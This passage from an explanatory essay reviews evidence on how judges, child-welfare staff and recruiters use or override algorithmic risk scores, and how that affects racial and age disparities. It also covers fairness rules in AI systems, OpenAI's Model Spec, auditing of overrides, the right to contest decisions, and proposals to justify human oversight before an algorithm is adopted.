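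A recruiter could easily make the same mistake. If the agent takes ten points off for a short previous job, and the recruiter sees the short job and moves the applicant down again, the applicant is penalized twice for the same thing. This further disadvantages any group whose members more often have short jobs, even if the recruiter has no view about that group.

The remaining 9 points may reflect prejudice or facts missing from the data, such as what the prosecutor asked for. Goh and colleagues measured how far decisions differed from the tool's advice, but they can't tell whether the judges consciously overrode that advice or even looked at it.

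*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) compares judges who often followed the recommendations with judges who seldom did. Those who often followed them released more than three times as many defendants, and their defendants reoffended at the same rate. Racial gaps in detention were smaller where judges followed the recommendations more. On this evidence, giving judges less discretion would have reduced both detention and racial disparity.

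A change in Kentucky's law provides clearer evidence of cause and effect. Judges there already knew whether the state's algorithm rated a defendant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011 the legislature added a recommendation not to require money bail from anyone rated low or moderate. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared cases before and after the change and on either side of the cut-off between moderate and high risk. Decisions not to require money bail rose by about half among low- and moderate-risk defendants. Some judges may have ignored the ratings until the law drew their attention to them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised such decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for defendants near the cut-off.

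The predictions had not changed, so Albright thinks the recommendation worked by protecting judges from blame. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that a judge's mistake is visible only when the judge is lenient and the defendant then misses court or commits a crime. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have behaved well. Judges who are free to decide may therefore respond to how a decision will look as well as to the case.

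An earlier draft of Albright's study also compared defendants by race. Before the law took effect, judges had treated Black and white defendants with low or moderate ratings much alike. The recommendation then raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Most of the difference arose because judges who saw more Black defendants changed their bail decisions less. So discretion can widen a racial gap across a state even if each judge treats both groups alike. The 2025 version has no section on race, so the result calls for some caution.

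### The same discretion, used well and badly

In the early 2000s, Virginia began to score people convicted of nonviolent felonies and to recommend alternatives to jail or prison for those with low scores. Judges could still incarcerate people with low scores or spare people with high ones. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one. When the score was too high for a recommendation, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to spare a Black defendant jail or prison than a white defendant with the same score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines.

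Statewide, the tool had no detectable effect on the racial gap in sentences. But in the courts where judges seemed to respond to it most, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17 per cent relative to white defendants'. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges departed from high scores more often for white defendants.

Judges also departed from the scores to protect young people. They were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to spare defendants under 23 than older ones with the same score. The tool gave youth a lot of weight because young people reoffend more, whereas courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. After the state adopted the tool, young defendants' chance of jail or prison rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, it would have risen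 by 15.

The departures for young defendants look like what human control is supposed to achieve. The judges responded to a moral reason that the algorithm could not take into account, since its designers had built it only to predict crime. Taking away their discretion would have removed this mercy along with the unequal treatment of Black defendants. The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), concludes that strict adherence to the algorithm would have reduced incarceration overall but increased sentences for the young.

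Judges might also depart from a score because they know something about the danger a defendant poses. Stevenson and Doleac tested for this by building a second prediction of reoffending from fuller data, but it did not help explain when judges departed from the score. Tulane University (2024) reported figures from another sentencing study that seem to suggest the opposite. About 14 per cent of people reoffended when the tool recommended an alternative to jail and the judge agreed, compared with almost 26 per cent when the judge chose jail instead. But the comparison can't show whether the judges had spotted the riskier people or jail made those people more likely to reoffend.

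A judge's agreement with a score can be just as hard to interpret. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, describes judges who cited scores selectively to justify harsh decisions. A judge who mentions the score only when it supports detention still fully controls the decision and can use the score as an excuse for it.

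This does not mean that risk scores usually make courts more discriminatory. Policy Research Associates' *Disparate Impact of Risk Assessments* summarises a systematic review in which most of the evidence showed no harsher treatment of racial and ethnic minorities, and more than a third of the articles found that the tools helped reduce existing disparities.

### Where human judgement improved the result

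Child protection offers better examples of discretion. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues had studied how hotline staff in Allegheny County use a risk score, and they repeated the study in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022) after the county gave them better data. In cases where staff had a choice, they would have investigated 67.9 per cent of the Black children and 50.0 per cent of the white children if they had followed the score. They actually investigated 50.2 and 43.1 per cent.

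Before the county introduced the tool, the figures had been 50.5 and 42.7 per cent. The staff therefore mainly prevented the tool from widening the old gap, rather than reducing it. It is unclear whether the staff or the tool judged individual cases better. The tool was 4.5 percentage points more accurate than the staff in the original analysis, but 2 points less accurate in the new one. The researchers no longer draw a conclusion either way.

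Unlike the Virginia judges, the child welfare staff studied in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) showed no sign of following the tool's recommendations more readily for one race than for another. The table compares the gaps between Black and white people in percentage points. In every case, Black people received the harsher or more intrusive treatment.

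| Decision | Gap if people had followed the tool | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|
| Release in New York violent felony cases where the tool advised it | 0 | 17 |
| Bail without money in Kentucky | 3.3 | 9.3 |
| Child welfare investigations in Allegheny County | 17.9 | 7.1 |

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial in another American child protection agency, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers chose which reported families to investigate. For a random selection of families, they could also see, but did not have to use, a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would enter foster care. Children's hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower when teams could see the score, although the teams investigated no more families overall.

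Notes from the teams' discussions suggest that, with the score, they did not have to search through a family's history and had more time to consider recent changes. They did not simply investigate the children with the highest scores. Gaps in harm between groups of children fell by about half, but these reductions were not statistically significant, and only 4 per cent of the children were Black. However, teams with the score investigated low-scoring Black children significantly less often than teams without it.

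The trial is strong evidence that an algorithm can help people who keep their discretion. It is weaker evidence on whether people improve on an algorithm, because the law did not allow the score to decide alone. Grimon and Mills had to estimate what would have happened if it had, and they estimated that the social workers did better on both children's safety and fairness.

Discretion worked better here than in the courts, perhaps because the social workers had fresh information about each allegation that the score left out, knew what went into the score, and had to discuss each decision with colleagues. The New York judges, by contrast, seem to have relied heavily on facts the tool had already used. This is a reason for the recruiting company to give the recruiter new information, such as a work sample, before allowing changes to the ranking.

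### When a fairness rule controls the user

A developer can try to prevent prejudiced control by building a fairness rule into the system. The recruiting agent could refuse to use career gaps, whatever the recruiter says. This would protect the women in the example, but it would also stop another employer from using the agent to find candidates for a scheme for people returning to work after caring for relatives.

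Rules about results can also conflict with each other. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to drive lorries, 80 of the men and 40 of the women have the necessary licence, and the company has 60 interviews to offer. Equal selection rates would mean interviewing 30 men and 30 women, so a qualified woman would be twice as likely to get an interview as a qualified man. Interviewing half of the qualified people in each group would mean 40 men and 20 women, which fails the four-fifths rule. A developer who builds one of these rules into a system chooses between them for every customer.

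OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, contains the same tension. The October 2026 version puts faithfulness to human intent first, but only within limits OpenAI sets.

If the recruiting agent ran on such a model, faithfulness would be a reason to follow the instruction to find people "like our current team", but OpenAI's limits on harm could be a reason to question it. When the two conflict, the outcome depends largely on those limits and the model's training, so OpenAI would have more say than the recruiter over what counts as unacceptable discrimination. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* describes a similar order in an earlier version of the spec, with OpenAI's rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. Rejected applicants have no place in that order because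 they give the model no instructions, so they depend on OpenAI, the developer and the user to consider their interests.

Some such limits are easy to defend. Without them, a model would help any employer discriminate in any way, and would do it efficiently if it followed instructions well. Publishing the limits also helps, because outsiders can then criticise them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) said the company wanted AI "that more people can access, understand, and help shape", but OpenAI still decides whether to change its rules. That authority is easier to accept when a rule repeats a law that already binds the user than when OpenAI chooses between standards that the law leaves open.

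### Auditing overrides and results

Some proposals would leave people in control but make it easier to see how they use it. The recruiting company could record the agent's ranking, each change the recruiter makes and the reason for it. If the recruiter moved up 60 of 300 men and 30 of 300 women, the company would have a pattern to investigate, even if each change looked reasonable on its own.

An audit that covers only overrides can miss the worst case. In the Washington experiment, most participants went along with a severely biased AI, so a log of their disagreements would have been nearly empty. The company also has to compare final results by group, including cases where the recruiter and the agent agreed. It has to check written reasons too, because a recruiter can learn which reasons go unquestioned, much as some judges cited risk scores when it suited them.

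The New York and Virginia studies are in effect audits of this kind, and they show that such audits can uncover patterns no judge would notice from single cases. Monitoring by group likewise revealed the reversed bias in Smart Check's pilot. Neither court study tested whether people decide more fairly once they see their own record. Goh and colleagues propose, but did not test, training judges and giving them regular information about the tool.

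A trial planned in Texas would address the question more directly. The William T. Grant Foundation describes public report cards showing how many people each judge detained, the average cash bail they set and the racial gaps in both, with a focus on defendants under 25. The foundation notes that individual feedback is standard in education and medicine but mostly missing from pretrial justice. Publishing these numbers could also backfire, because a judge who fears blame for releasing someone might close a racial gap by detaining more white defendants.

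### The right to contest and divided authority

A right to contest gives some power to the people affected by a system's decisions. An applicant could ask why the agent rejected them, correct a mistake and have someone else reconsider the decision. Under the GDPR, people can contest certain important decisions based solely on automated processing. The word "solely" gives companies a perverse incentive to add a recruiter who approves every rejection without reading it, since this might free them from the duty. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in a case about the credit agency SCHUFA, ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

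Even a strong right to contest decisions depends on applicants knowing that something went wrong. A woman with a career gap sees her own rejection but not the other 79, so someone has to collect the complaints and look for a pattern. The person who reviews her case may also share the first recruiter's view of career gaps. The studies of courts and child protection did not test whether contesting decisions narrows gaps between groups, so the case for the right currently rests more on fairness to the individual than on evidence that it reduces bias.

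Companies can also divide authority, so that no single person's prejudice controls the system. The recruiter might set the job criteria, a second person might have to approve any that affect one group more than another, and a committee that includes applicants' representatives might choose the measure of fairness. Grimon and Mills found that the score improved fairness more in larger teams. This evidence is only suggestive, because the agency did not assign workers to teams at random.

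Dividing authority makes it harder to trace responsibility. If the recruiter, the second person and the committee each assume that one of the others has checked for discrimination, the company's attempt to prevent bias has created a responsibility gap. Each needs a defined decision to answer for, and one person should answer for the whole system.

### Justifying the overseer as well as the algorithm

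Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, would begin scrutiny before an institution starts to use an algorithm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that they require people to do things that, on the evidence, people do badly. Such policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable because a human is nominally there to catch its errors.

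Green proposes a two-stage process for public bodies. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. It would then have to let the public review that justification, and could adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval. Under this approach, an agency could not count a caseworker's check of each flag as a safeguard without evidence that such checks work.

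An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the EU's AI Act was still a proposal, made a similar recommendation. It called for randomised trials of human oversight as part of the approval process for high-risk systems, and advised against using any system whose biases the overseers could not prevent. The final Act does not go that far. Corrêa and colleagues think the Act only partly supports the hopes people have for oversight. One reason is that it lacks rules for oversight by organisations, as opposed to individuals.

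Parts of Green's approach are feasible. Grimon and Mills tested an algorithm together with the people who used it, and Amsterdam measured its caseworkers' bias as well as its model's. None of the studies discussed here tested the complete procedure, which ends with public approval. The procedure would take time and money, and a short trial could miss rare harms or a slow decline in overseers' attention.

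Democratic review also needs its own legal limits, because a majority may approve a system that treats a minority badly, and no trial can remove that risk. But it gives a public agency a legitimate way to decide which reasons its systems should follow, instead of leaving that to a vendor or to whoever is on duty. A private employer such as the recruiting company has no electorate. A regulator or an agreement with employees' representatives could play part of that role, though neither necessarily protects the applicants the company rejects.
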